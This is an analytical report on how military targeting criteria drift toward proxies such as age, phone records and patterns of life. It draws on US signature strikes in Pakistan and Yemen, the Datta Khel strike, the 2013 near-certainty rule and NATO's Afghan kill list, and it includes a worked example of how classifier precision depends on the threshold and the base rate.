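# How targeting criteria drift toward convenient proxies once classification is automated

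## Targeting criteria, proxies and classifiers

A targeting criterion is a rule that specifies which facts about a person, vehicle or building permit an attack. When two armies fight, the criterion for people is fairly easy to apply because uniforms identify the soldiers. Members of armed groups such as al-Qaeda or the Taliban often dress like everyone around them. An attacker who cannot identify a man has to rely on what sensors can detect, such as his apparent age, the road he takes, the phones he calls and the people he travels with. Each of these is a proxy, an observable feature used in place of the fact the criterion requires.

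Proxy drift is a gradual change in which a decision comes to rest on features that are easier to observe but less closely tied to the property that matters. It can happen in an armed force without anybody deciding that it should, and it doesn't require a computer. Militaries have handed part of the sorting to software, often decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person formally decides. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, stressed that the legal duty stays with the people who use such a system, because a machine cannot comply with the law on their behalf.

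### What the law makes decisive, and what a camera can see

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, lets armed forces attack fighters but not civilians. Regular soldiers are lawful targets because of their status as members of the armed forces, so an army cook can be attacked even on a quiet day. The main exceptions are medics, chaplains and soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. Whether a civilian can be attacked depends on conduct. Civilians who participate directly in hostilities lose their legal protection from attack for as long as they do so. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, this rule applies both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

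Members of armed groups are harder to classify, because no national law enrols them and the treaties do not define membership. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out the ICRC's definition after expert meetings held from 2003 to 2008. A person counts as a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. An attacker may strike him at any time while he holds that role. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, and so do people who buy, smuggle or make its weapons outside any specific operation. The guidance is not legally binding, but under it an attacker may have to distinguish between two people in the same movement by the role each one has.

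On Melzer's reading, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the person is protected. The US Defense Department used to object in its *Law of War Manual* that such a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. In 2023 it revised the manual, which now requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise (as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*).

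Observers cannot see a combat function or direct participation in hostilities from an aircraft alone. A combat function is a role someone holds over months, and whether an act counts as direct participation depends partly on its purpose. A drone's camera records a figure's size, gait, movements and companions, while intercepted phone data provides contacts and locations. Surveillance teams can combine this material into a pattern of life, a record of the routine of a person or place, and infer the person's role from it.

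The law does not forbid inference. Melzer accepts that repeatedly fighting for a group may reveal a continuous function, and that certain weapons can be a sign of one. He rules out abstract affiliation and family ties, which he considers prone to error and abuse. The reliability of an inference therefore depends largely on how well the chosen signs separate fighters from civilians. Bruun and Bo (2025), military AI researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give two examples of poor signs in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*. A system's designers might treat prepaid phone cards as a mark of the enemy where migrant workers also rely on them, or treat a group of armed men as a target where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Bruun and Bo argue that the danger is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because every target profile must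 then rely on assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

The US military used convenient proxies for targeting long before classification was automated. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes Colin Powell's memoir of the Vietnam War on the "MAM", or military-age male, a man or older boy who looked to be of fighting age. If a helicopter crew saw a peasant who looked suspicious, the pilot fired in front of him. If he moved, the crew took the movement as hostile intent and fired at him. The test was meant to detect intent, but it measured whether a man would run from gunfire, which farmers and guerrillas both do. Zenko adds that US military doctrine does not define the term, and that soldiers in unsecured parts of Afghanistan could require a biometric scan of any "fighting-age" male, defined as ages fifteen to seventy.

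### Personality strikes and signature strikes

Accounts of American drone warfare distinguish personality strikes, which target named people whose identities have been established, from signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour or characteristics match a pattern. In a lecture that UCLA wrote up, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller cited the 2011 killing of Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen as a personality strike. Such cases drew the most public attention, but Heller (2013) wrote in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* that the vast majority of US drone attacks up to then were signature strikes.

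A signature strike can be lawful and careful even when nobody knows the target's name. A man firing a mortar at a village matches a very good signature, because the observed act is itself direct participation in hostilities. A man of about thirty in a convoy on a particular road also matches a signature, but getting from what the camera captures to what the law requires takes much more inference. The CIA's deputy director was describing men of this second kind when, by Zenko's account, he told President Obama that the agency could see many military-age males associated with terrorist activity, "but we don't necessarily know who they are."

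Mistakes are also easier to discover when a strike has a named target, because the identification can be proved wrong if the man turns up alive or a family buries someone who was not the target. After a signature strike, the attackers may never learn who the dead were, and so may reuse the pattern used to select them without correcting it.

### Features, scores and precision

A signature is a simple classifier. A classifier is a procedure, human or computer, that assigns cases to categories from their features, the recorded facts about each case. An analyst's mental checklist is a classifier, and so is a statistical model that processes the phone records of an entire country. To build such a model, engineers take past cases labelled "fighter" or "not a fighter". A label is the recorded answer, right or wrong, on which a classifier is trained or judged. Training adjusts the weight of each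 feature until the model's scores separate the two labelled groups as well as they can, so a model trained on wrong labels will learn the errors too. The engineers or their commanders then choose a threshold, the score above which a classifier's output is treated as a positive.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, describes an invented case built from technologies that the two groups say are already in military use. A phone enters a building that an army is watching, and telecoms records link it to Christo, a thirty-year-old man. The army's software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing force, and it classifies anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven, partly because about 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections are in the opposing army, he made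 six calls to its members in two weeks, and cameras tracked him near one of its bases three times. A man who lived near the base and had a brother stationed there could easily have the same record.

A seven has no legal meaning in itself. What a commander needs to know is how many of the people at seven or above are really fighters. The share of flagged people who really have the property is the classifier's precision, and it depends on three quantities:

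- the detection rate *d*, the share of fighters whom the classifier flags;
- the false positive rate *f*, the share of people who lack the property but are flagged as having it;
- the base rate *b*, the share of the whole population that has the property.

The formula is

precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the fraction of the population who are fighters and on the list. The denominator is the fraction who are on the list, whether or not they are fighters.

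Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 men, of whom 10,000 are fighters, a base rate of 1%. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters flagged | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 8,000 of 10,000 (80%) |
| Other men flagged | 990 of 990,000 (0.1%) | 9,900 of 990,000 (1%) |
| Total flagged | 5,990 | 17,900 |
| Precision | 83% | 45% |

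At the strict setting, about five in six of the men on the list are fighters. At the looser one, more than half are not, although the classifier still correctly leaves 99% of the men who are not fighters off the list. An official could truthfully quote that 99% and still mislead listeners about how many of the listed men are fighters. Loosening the threshold adds 11,910 names, of which only 3,000, about one in four, belong to fighters, a lower share than in the looser list as a whole.

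Precision depends just as much on the base rate, which engineers don't control. At the looser threshold, precision rises to about 90% in a region where 100,000 of the million men are fighters and falls to about 7% where only 1,000 are, with no change in the software or its settings. A force that tests a system where fighters are common and then runs it on a general population should expect a much less precise list than its tests suggested.

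In a real war all three quantities are uncertain. To measure a false positive rate, someone has to find out independently who the flagged people were, which the force could not do when it turned to proxies.

### What can change while the rule reads the same

An official rule permitting attacks on "active members of armed group X" might keep the same wording for ten years while the set of people it exposes to attack grows. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into stages. First, someone decides which class of people is a lawful target. Someone then chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class, whether soldiers on the ground, analysts with files or partly automated software. Next, someone selects the features to sort by, and finally the sorting takes place. Wolf aims to show that the duty to verify targets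 applies at every stage, whereas earlier writing had concentrated on the human operator at the end. His scheme also shows how little of the process the wording of a rule governs, since four things can change while the wording stays the same.

The features that analysts accept as evidence can change. Analysts who once wanted to see a man carry a weapon into a known base may come to accept a record that he called someone who did. Evidence of calls is easier to collect because phone records, unlike cameras, cover everybody, but it also takes in many more people who have never fought.

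The threshold can change, with the effects described above. For example, someone might lower the cut-off from eight to seven because commanders want more targets, while the rule about active members stays the same.

A force can change how it labels the people it kills. Zenko quotes a *New York Times* report, based on several administration officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counting this way changes only the recorded result of a strike, so a force that does it will record few civilian deaths even if its proxies are poor.

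Human review before action can change too. In Airwars' invented case, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence on Christo, skips part of it and confirms the score. That review meets a requirement that a human approve each target, just as three days of work would. But the outcomes could differ greatly. If reviewers approved every name on the looser list above, precision would stay at 45%. If they caught nine in ten of its 9,900 mistaken names and removed no real fighters, precision would rise to 89%, higher than the strict threshold achieves without review.

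Checks also depend on institutions around the analyst. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Pete Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers, including the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and for abolishing the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm to civilians. These steps don't change the definition of a lawful target, but they reduce the number of people who can object that a particular target does not meet it.

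Governments sometimes change targeting criteria openly. In early 2025 Hegseth confirmed that he had eased restrictions on US airstrikes and raids abroad and, as The Hill reported, had broadened the range of people US forces could target beyond the senior leaders of terrorist organisations. Such a policy change can widen targeting more than drift does, and it needs a different explanation, so analysts should distinguish the two wherever the evidence allows.

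### What each kind of evidence can prove

The evidence is often limited. Wolf writes that lawyers generally have difficulty getting reliable accounts of how these systems work, and he bases his own analysis on a magazine investigation whose factual basis, he notes, is debated. Most of what the public knows comes from four kinds of source.

Leaked documents are the strongest evidence of what an organisation wrote down for its own use. A slide or manual can show which features a system took as input, or what error rate its builders measured, at a particular date, but not whether anyone fired a missile because of the output. A briefing may also describe a prototype or a system the organisation only hoped to build.

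Anonymous officials can describe practice, which documents often leave out. For years they were almost the only source on signature strikes. Zenko observed that more than four years after the tactic became public, no administration official had acknowledged or defended it on the record. When several officials independently describe the same practice, their accounts are good evidence that it existed. Their accounts are much weaker evidence on matters of degree, because officials choose what to disclose and nobody can hold them accountable for what they say. Unnamed officials said that the criteria for signature strikes had become "tighter" under Obama, but the only change Zenko could identify was a new name for them.

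Official inquiries give the closest view of a single decision because investigators can obtain the video, the logs and the testimony of the people in the room. The Intercept (2023) used freedom of information law to obtain the US military's investigation of a drone strike in Somalia, the first such report on an American drone strike in Africa to become public. The file shows that after the first missile, the team decided to kill what it took to be a lone survivor running from the vehicle. There were in fact two people, a woman named Luul Dahir Mohamed and a four-year-old girl, Mariam Shilow Muse, whose presence should have stopped the attack. A casualty count could not have revealed that the team had miscounted the people on the screen. But the military decides which incidents to investigate, so its files are not a random sample of its strikes. Official totals have the same weakness. Zahn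 (2026) found in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the US military had admitted to its biggest civilian harm incidents in years but had still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

Casualty recorders collect local reports, names and photographs of the dead. They can show that people whom their communities regarded as civilians were killed, and how far their count differs from the official one. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while US forces have confirmed five. Recorders also have to classify the dead, often with little information. Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status* explains that recorders who adopt the categories of humanitarian law have to apply the concept of continuous combat function themselves. A count of the dead also cannot show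 why an attacker chose these people. The totals alone cannot establish whether a gap as wide as the one in Somalia comes from poor proxies, a broad official definition of "militant", mistaken local reports or deaths that the military never investigated.

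## Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration directed the CIA to use armed drones against Osama bin Laden, other senior al-Qaeda figures and the Taliban leaders who had fled to Pakistan's tribal areas. In most cases the agency could kill only people whose names were on an approved list, according to officials quoted in HeraldNet's *U.S. drones get wider leeway to kill militants* (2010). By 2010 the agency did not know the names of most of the people it killed, or had only fragments of information about them. As far as officials have described the campaign, people classified targets at every stage, and software only helped them trace connections.

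### From names to patterns

The CIA carried out an early strike of this kind in Yemen in November 2002. Its target was Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that had bombed the warship USS Cole. An analyst recognised his voice on a call from a car full of men. The missile killed Harithi, four Yemenis the CIA could not name and an American citizen it did not know was in the car. Zenko calls this a signature strike, though the term fits only the men with Harithi, since the CIA had identified him. The women in the group had taken a second car. An unnamed official said, "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," but gave no similar reason for sparing the unidentified men.

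In Pakistan, the US and Pakistani governments at first both had to agree before the CIA could fire, which rarely happened, according to the journalist Joby Warrick, quoted in Lawfare. Bush then widened the targeting criterion twice in 2008. Early that year he let operators attack suspected leaders without confirming their identities. They could strike a convoy that had the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. In the summer he lowered the threshold again, to what one of his officials called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard", adding, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." The CIA applied this standard to its own targets before firing, without a judge or jury hearing both sides as they would in court.

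Both changes were presidential decisions, so they count as policy, not drift. But they left CIA analysts to decide which behaviour marked a man as a militant, and that part of the criterion could loosen without another order. Analysts built a pattern of life from drone video and other intelligence, sometimes over several days. Engel and Windrem (2013) reported in *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* that analysts also searched data for links. An analyst could compare an unknown man's visits, meetings, calls and emails with those of known militants.

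Some of the resulting signatures were weak. *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders* (Landay) describes classified reports of attacks on vehicles a few days after their occupants had visited the site of an earlier drone strike, or had driven between compounds linked to al-Qaeda and other groups. Both fighters and relatives of the dead might visit a bombed house. State Department officials complained to the White House that the CIA's criteria were too lax. *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reports a joke in government that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb makers or farmers.

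### What Obama learned, and what he approved

When Barack Obama became president in January 2009, he did not know that the CIA attacked people it had not identified. Daniel Klaidman's book *Kill or Capture*, excerpted in Newsweek's *Drones Silent Killers*, describes how Obama found out. On 23 January, CIA director Michael Hayden told him about a strike planned for that day against al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders. The missile hit the wrong compound, in the village of Karez Kot, and killed a tribal elder and four members of his family, including two children.

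The next day, Obama asked Hayden how the agency vetted its targets and first heard of signature strikes. Hayden's deputy, Steve Kappes, explained that they targeted military-age males whose identities the agency did not know. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. Hayden defended the practice, arguing that attacks on groups killed more militants than attacks on individuals did, and that militants who were afraid to gather would find it harder to train and plot.

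Obama let the strikes continue, but he required the CIA director, or the deputy in the director's absence, to authorise each one. A source familiar with his thinking said he wanted to know "what assurances do I have that there aren't women and children there?" Such assurances would not have established whether the men were fighters.

He also set an early version of the "near certainty" standard. If the CIA was not nearly certain that a strike would kill no civilians, he wanted to decide personally whether it went ahead. Counterterrorism officials told Becker and Shane that this directive did not change the programme much. Attacks rose from just over 30 in Bush's last year to about 53 in 2009, with another 34 by early May 2010. A former senior intelligence official told Engel and Windrem that as many as half of the strikes in 2009 and 2010 were signature strikes.

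Obama was stricter about Yemen for three years. A strike there in December 2009 killed its intended target along with two neighbouring families. After a man trained by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to blow up an airliner that Christmas, the Defense Department asked for authority to carry out signature strikes there. Obama and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, refused, according to Lawfare's account of Klaidman's book. The military asked again after US forces killed bin Laden in May 2011. It also proposed killing 11 named operatives at once, and Obama cut the list to four. In June he told a briefing that the United States was not in Yemen "to get involved in some domestic conflict."

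Obama changed his mind in the spring of 2012 and approved what officials now called terrorist attack disruption strikes, or TADS. Officials told Becker and Shane that the criteria were tighter than those in Pakistan because they required evidence of a threat to the United States. Klaidman reports that Obama made the decision because al-Qaeda's branch was seizing territory, the White House feared that Yemen's army would collapse, and he concluded that he had to defend it. Those reasons fit poorly with the officials' description, since a fighter besieging a Yemeni garrison might have no plans against Americans. Either officials accepted fairly loose evidence of a threat, or many of the fighters who worried them remained off limits. They kept the criteria secret, so outsiders could not tell which. By Klaidman's account, American drones struck Yemen more often that spring than in the previous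 nine years combined.

### Who the strikes killed

The first detailed figures came from US government sources. Entous (2010), in *How The White House Learned To Love The Drone*, reported for Reuters that the CIA believed it had killed 500 militants in Pakistan since the summer of 2008. About 14 were top-tier figures and another 25 were mid-to-high-level organisers, together about 8% of the total.

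Those figures show how far the campaign had moved from its original purpose, but not that the other 92% were civilians. Foot soldiers can be lawful targets, and Bush's orders allowed the CIA to attack them. The figures' main weakness is that the CIA itself labeled the dead "militants", mostly without knowing their names. Peter Bergen, who tracked the strikes from news reports, measured the same shift without relying on the CIA's count of militants. In Senate testimony, he said that about a third of the strikes in Pakistan under Bush had killed a militant leader, compared with less than 13% under Obama.

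Landay's 2013 account for the news agency McClatchy drew on top-secret intelligence reports containing the CIA's estimates for each strike. In the year to September 2011, the CIA killed up to 482 people. It assessed at least 265 of them as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists rather than senior al-Qaeda leaders. According to news reports from those months, six top al-Qaeda leaders were killed. Of the 95 strikes, 43 hit groups other than al-Qaeda, including the Haqqani network, which fought US troops in Afghanistan, and factions of the Pakistani Taliban, which mainly fought Pakistan's government. Officials were still saying publicly that they targeted "specific senior operational leaders" of al-Qaeda and associated forces.

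Engel and Windrem of NBC News reviewed documents on 114 strikes carried out over 14 months. In 26 of the strikes, which caused about a quarter of the deaths, the CIA described the dead only as "other militants", a label it used when it could not work out which group they belonged to. NBC apparently had some of the same documents as McClatchy, according to Zenko's *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

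Proxies could mislead the CIA even when it was looking for a named man. In February 2010 it expected Badruddin Haqqani, the Haqqani network's second-in-command, to attend a relative's funeral. Operators watching by drone mistook another mourner for him because people greeted the man often and treated him with deference. They destroyed his car after he left the funeral, killing Badruddin's younger brother Mohammad. Friends described Mohammad as a religious student with no part in terrorism, while an intelligence report called him an active member of the network but not a leader. The CIA took another 18 months to find and kill Badruddin.

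### How the CIA counted the dead

The documents NBC reviewed list about 600 deaths, with only one civilian among them, the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. Zenko argues that a civilian count this low is plausible only under the counting rule Becker and Shane had reported a year earlier, which presumed that military-age males in a strike zone were combatants.

The rule applied only to records of past strikes, but it could influence later strikes. If an agency records unknown dead men as militants, its signatures will appear to succeed almost every time, and it will have little reason to tighten them.

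Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic. One said that al-Qaeda was secretive and paranoid, and that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides on trucks carrying guns and bombs to the border. That is a good argument for trucks full of weapons, but fighters also spent time among people uninvolved in their war. An Associated Press investigation, republished as the Center for Public Integrity's *New light on Pakistani drone war's death toll* (2012), describes a strike on a compound where, villagers said, Taliban fighters had joined evening prayers during Ramadan. The strike killed seven fighters and seven tribesmen, including a ten-year-old boy. Under the reported rule, the CIA would have counted the adult tribesmen as combatants unless later evidence cleared them.

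Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they did not believe the administration's claim that civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama were in single digits. Government officials outside the CIA also took their concerns to the White House, and one of them called the method "guilt by association". The same official said of the people doing the counting, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

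It is disputed whether the rule was ever formal policy. In May 2013 the White House denied in a fact sheet that all men of military age near a target counted as combatants, as Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) noted. Becker and Shane had written "in effect", which describes a result and not necessarily a written instruction. They also reported an exception for men whom later intelligence cleared, so the White House could deny that the CIA counted *all* such men as combatants without contradicting them.

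Other officials described the practice slightly differently. Former officials told Entous that the CIA considered several indicators, including gender, and generally counted women as non-combatants. Engel and Windrem's sources said the agency stopped counting a dead person as a combatant only if a preponderance of the evidence showed that he was a civilian. None of these accounts quotes a written rule about military-age males, but in all of them the CIA presumed that the men it killed were combatants. That presumption would produce much the same totals with or without a formal policy. Overturning it required evidence about who a man had been, which the CIA often lacked after a signature strike.

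The presumption about military-age males does not explain every civilian missing from the CIA's count. The one civilian death in Landay's documents came from a strike in North Waziristan on 22 April 2011. Villagers told the Associated Press that a strike there that day had killed three children and two women in a room next to the militants' guest room. If the two reports describe the same attack, as seems likely, the CIA missed four of these women and children. A US official said that observers had seen no women or children in the compound before the strike.

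Even the CIA's count contradicted what the administration told the public. In June 2011 Brennan said that no civilian had died in US drone strikes for almost a year, but the leaked documents recorded a civilian death two months before he spoke (Woods and Serle, 2013).

### The Datta Khel meeting

On 17 March 2011 several dozen men sat in two large circles at a bus depot in Datta Khel, in North Waziristan. They were holding a jirga, a traditional meeting, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. At about 10:45 a.m. a drone fired a missile into one of the circles. Several more followed, and at least one hit the other circle. Airwars lists 33 victims whom various sources have identified by name as civilians.

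US officials said that the group was heavily armed, that some of its members had connections to al-Qaeda, and that all of them had "acted in a manner consistent with AQ-linked militants." A former official later told NBC that the attack was a signature strike. The features the officials cited would fit this meeting as well as a gathering of militants. Pashtuns in the region customarily carry weapons, and Landay notes that militants and ordinary tribesmen there dress alike. Several members of the government's armed tribal police had come because the authorities were helping to resolve the dispute, and at least five of them died.

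Taliban members also attended the meeting. They controlled the area, and villagers said any decision would need their approval. The Tech (2011) reported that the Taliban also taxed the mine operators' exports. Their presence was therefore poor evidence about the other men there.

There was evidence that the men were not a militant gathering, though some of it was outside the camera's view. They met outdoors in daylight for two days, and the Pakistani army had known about the meeting for ten days. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction based on witness statements and satellite images, concludes that the drones must have observed the gathering on its first day. More hours of video might only have confirmed that armed men were sitting together, but the Pakistani army could have explained why.

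Accounts of how many militants were there differ widely.

| Account | People | Militants among them | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US documents, reported by Engel and Windrem | 20 to 22 killed | all ("other militants") | 100% |
| Taliban sources, cited by Airwars | 26 killed | 12 | 46% |
| An intelligence official, quoted by The Tech | 32 present | 13 | 41% |
| Villagers, in the Center for Public Integrity article | 42 killed | 4 | 10% |

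According to every account except the American one, fewer than half of the men were militants. The US documents also give a death toll about half the villagers' figure. US officials said they had relied on the number of people visible in their surveillance. Gul Ahmed, a local farmer, said there were 42 caskets at the funeral and gave the victims' names.

A mistaken pattern may not fully explain the strike, which came a day after Pakistan released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two men in Lahore. Airwars cites reports that the US ambassador tried to stop the attack and the CIA's director overruled him, and that an American official called it retaliation for Davis's imprisonment. If that is true, the loose criterion made an attack on the meeting easy to justify but did not cause it.

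Datta Khel was also far worse than the other attacks that the Associated Press examined. Its reporter interviewed roughly 80 villagers about ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous 18 months. They said that at least 138 of the 194 dead, about 70%, were militants, and without Datta Khel the share was nearly 90%. The ten strikes were not a random sample, and the investigation did not separate signature strikes from attacks on named people. Still, the figures suggest that the CIA was not choosing its targets blindly. The CIA could identify militants in most attacks and still fail badly when a large civilian gathering looked like a militant one.

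### The "near certainty" rule of 2013

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter standards for strikes outside war zones. A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", and the attackers needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not kill or injure non-combatants. In 2009 near certainty had determined which strikes needed the president's personal approval, but it now became a general condition for attacking.

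The rule did not require anyone to know the target's name. The full guidelines stayed secret until 2016. They still set out a process for approving signature strikes, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016). Besides strikes on known "high value" terrorists, officials could approve strikes on some other "terrorist target", such as a group of people behaving suspiciously, a vehicle or a building. An operator could be nearly certain that such a group was present without knowing who belonged to it. The second requirement, near certainty that no civilian would die, was much easier to meet if officials did not count the unknown men in view as civilians.

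The standard did not apply in declared theatres of war such as Afghanistan. *Double Standards* (2021), a statistical study of the standard's effect in Pakistan, could not determine how many mistakes it might prevent in those theatres. Pakistan may also have been partly exempt. The legal charity Reprieve cites media reports from 2015 that Obama had secretly allowed signature strikes to continue in Pakistan, and probably in Yemen, after he announced the new standards. Any later fall in civilian deaths is hard to credit to the standard just by comparing the years before and after it, because the White House expected to carry out fewer strikes anyway as US forces left Afghanistan.

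President Trump replaced Obama's guidelines with looser ones in 2017. Officials who reviewed the looser guidelines under President Biden found that the instructions for some countries still required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill women or children, but only "reasonable certainty" that it would not kill civilian men.

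## The kill list and Operation Haymaker in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, where Obama's near-certainty standard did not apply, NATO and American special operations forces hunted people named on the Joint Prioritized Effects List. The list covered people whom ISAF, the NATO-led force in the country, wanted to kill, capture or watch. An attack on a listed person was a personality strike, so the attackers should not have had to guess from a stranger's behaviour whether he was a fighter. Two leaks show that they still relied on proxies to find the people on the list and to classify whoever died with them.

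### How names entered the list

The first leak appeared in December 2014 in Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists*. The magazine had seen secret NATO and intelligence documents from 2009 to 2011, including a complete copy of the list, which held 669 names in the summer of 2010 and 744 that September. Some of the documents came from the archive of Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency.

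The names on the list changed quickly. Serial numbers had reached 2,058 by October 2009, according to a Guardian report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and America's Kill Lists*. A Taliban commander attacked by a British helicopter in February 2011 was number 3,673. If officials numbered the entries in order, they added at least 1,600 in 16 months, more than twice as many as the list held at any one time.

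Staff spent a month or more collecting evidence, such as recorded phone calls, informants' reports and photographs, before an ISAF regional commander decided whether to add someone to the list. Each entry had a priority from one, the highest, to four. Some entries authorised only surveillance or arrest. Atta Mohammed Noor, a provincial governor and former warlord, was number 1,722, but NATO only gathered information on him.

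The criterion depended partly on which country applied it. German commanders could nominate only people who had ordered, prepared or taken part in attacks, and had to send the evidence to their military headquarters and defence ministry at home. In September 2010 only 11 of the 744 targets were in the north, which Germany controlled. The eastern province of Kunar alone had 44, according to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. The stricter rule may explain only part of that gap. Egon Ramms, a retired German general, told Der Spiegel that the Germans had run a stabilisation mission while the Americans "conducted a war."

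Elsewhere, officers accepted reasons for listing someone that had little to do with his role in the fighting. In 2010 they listed an Afghan army corporal named Hussein, whom they suspected of involvement in an attack on ISAF troops. He had deserted, presumably to join the Taliban. In their assessment, they argued that killing him would "send a clear message to any other potential 'sleepers'." Deterrence may be a reason to pursue one fighter before another, but it doesn't help establish who is a fighter.

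NATO added drug traffickers to the list openly. In October 2008 its defence ministers declared drug networks "legitimate targets." The UN estimated that the Taliban earned $300 million a year from the trade, and according to an NSA document that cited this estimate, NATO could not defeat them without disrupting it. Early in 2009 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, Bantz John Craddock, ordered his forces to extend targeted killing to drug producers. He considered it unnecessary to prove that a particular farmer, courier or dealer passed money to the insurgents. Ramms, then still serving, called the order illegal, and after a dispute NATO changed it to require an investigation of each case. The Red Cross reprints Der Spiegel's original report on the order as a teaching case, *Afghanistan, Drug Dealers as Legitimate Targets*.

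This was a change of policy, like Bush's orders to the CIA, and it did more than loosen the evidence required. Melzer's guidance protects even people who finance an armed group, and Craddock would have let NATO attack drug dealers without establishing that they financed an armed group.

Most targets in Kunar were minor figures. Only one was rated priority one, and more than 80% were rated priority three. A former member of the US Navy's SEAL Team 6 told the New York Times that by 2010 "guys were going after street thugs." The pace of operations may have contributed. In August 2010 the ISAF commander, David Petraeus, told diplomats that his forces had neutralised at least 365 insurgent commanders in three months. A 2009 CIA study had found that the Taliban were good at replacing lost leaders, so removing four commanders a day would keep producing new, more junior ones to list.

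Local informants could also mislead the Americans. Early in the war, a business rival falsely told them that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, was a militant. US forces bombed his house and killed several of his relatives, which helped turn him into a formidable insurgent leader. By 2012 his photograph was on an American chart of militant connections.

### Phones and voices in place of people

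To find the people on the list, drones and Eurofighter jets searched continuously for signals from phone numbers that intelligence agencies had linked to the Taliban. When a phone came on, analysts compared the speaker's voice with an archived recording, if they had one. According to Der Spiegel, it was enough for a suspect to give his name once during a monitored call. For the next 24 hours, the military treated that voice recognition as "positive target identification", which could justify an airstrike.

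A voice match is fairly good evidence of who was speaking during the call, but much weaker evidence of who is carrying the phone 20 hours later. If a man lends his phone to his brother, the tracking system will still locate the phone accurately, but it will be following the brother.

The second leak, The Drone Papers, described errors of this kind. The Intercept published the series in October 2015, using slides from an anonymous member of the intelligence community who had worked on such operations. One slide shows how the watchlist on drone crews' screens linked codes for SIM cards and handsets to particular people. Analysts tracked phone numbers and email addresses, which they called "selectors", and the source said they attributed them to the wrong people stunningly often. Months or years later they might discover that a supposed target's phone had been "his mother's phone the whole time."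 Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in The Intercept's *Firing Blind* that someone had to confirm the person was there "because what you really intercepted was the phone."

Forces in Afghanistan also had evidence that didn't come from phones. A British document describes watching for a target's clothing or gait. In Waygal, a district where US agencies had many informants, only a third of the active targets had phones that the Americans could track well. But the phone was central enough that Pentagon analysts timed operations by it, counting the days from targeting a selector to acting on it. The median for operations in 2008 was 11 days, according to The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015).

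The proxy also became less reliable as the Taliban learned about it and told their fighters to stop using mobile phones. Conrad (2014), in *Germany and the death lists*, describes trying to reach two Taliban spokesmen whose phones stayed off all morning, perhaps because they switched them on only to make calls. If the most careful fighters gave up their phones, those still in use would more often belong to minor figures or to people who did not know anyone was hunting them. In these operations, analysts looked for the phone of someone they already suspected, whereas the NSA's SKYNET programme searched phone records to identify suspects.

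Correct identification did not always protect bystanders either. The helicopter crew that attacked number 3,673 in February 2011 had found the right man, Mullah Niaz Mohammed. The gunner lost sight of him while the helicopter circled, and his missile hit a father and son instead, killing the boy. The pilot then fired 100 rounds at the mullah and critically wounded him.

### From nomination to strike

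The fullest account of the approval process comes from a study that the Pentagon's surveillance task force circulated in 2013. It concerns Yemen and Somalia, where the rules were tighter than in Afghanistan, and The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* explains the steps. Intelligence staff from the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) summarised the case against a suspect on a short profile called a "baseball card." They sent it with an operational plan to the regional command, which passed it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary. The president's senior security advisers reviewed it before he decided.

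JSOC then had 60 days to attack. The regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA's station chief and the host government all had to agree to the strike itself. The rules also required a low estimate of harm to civilians and "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them.

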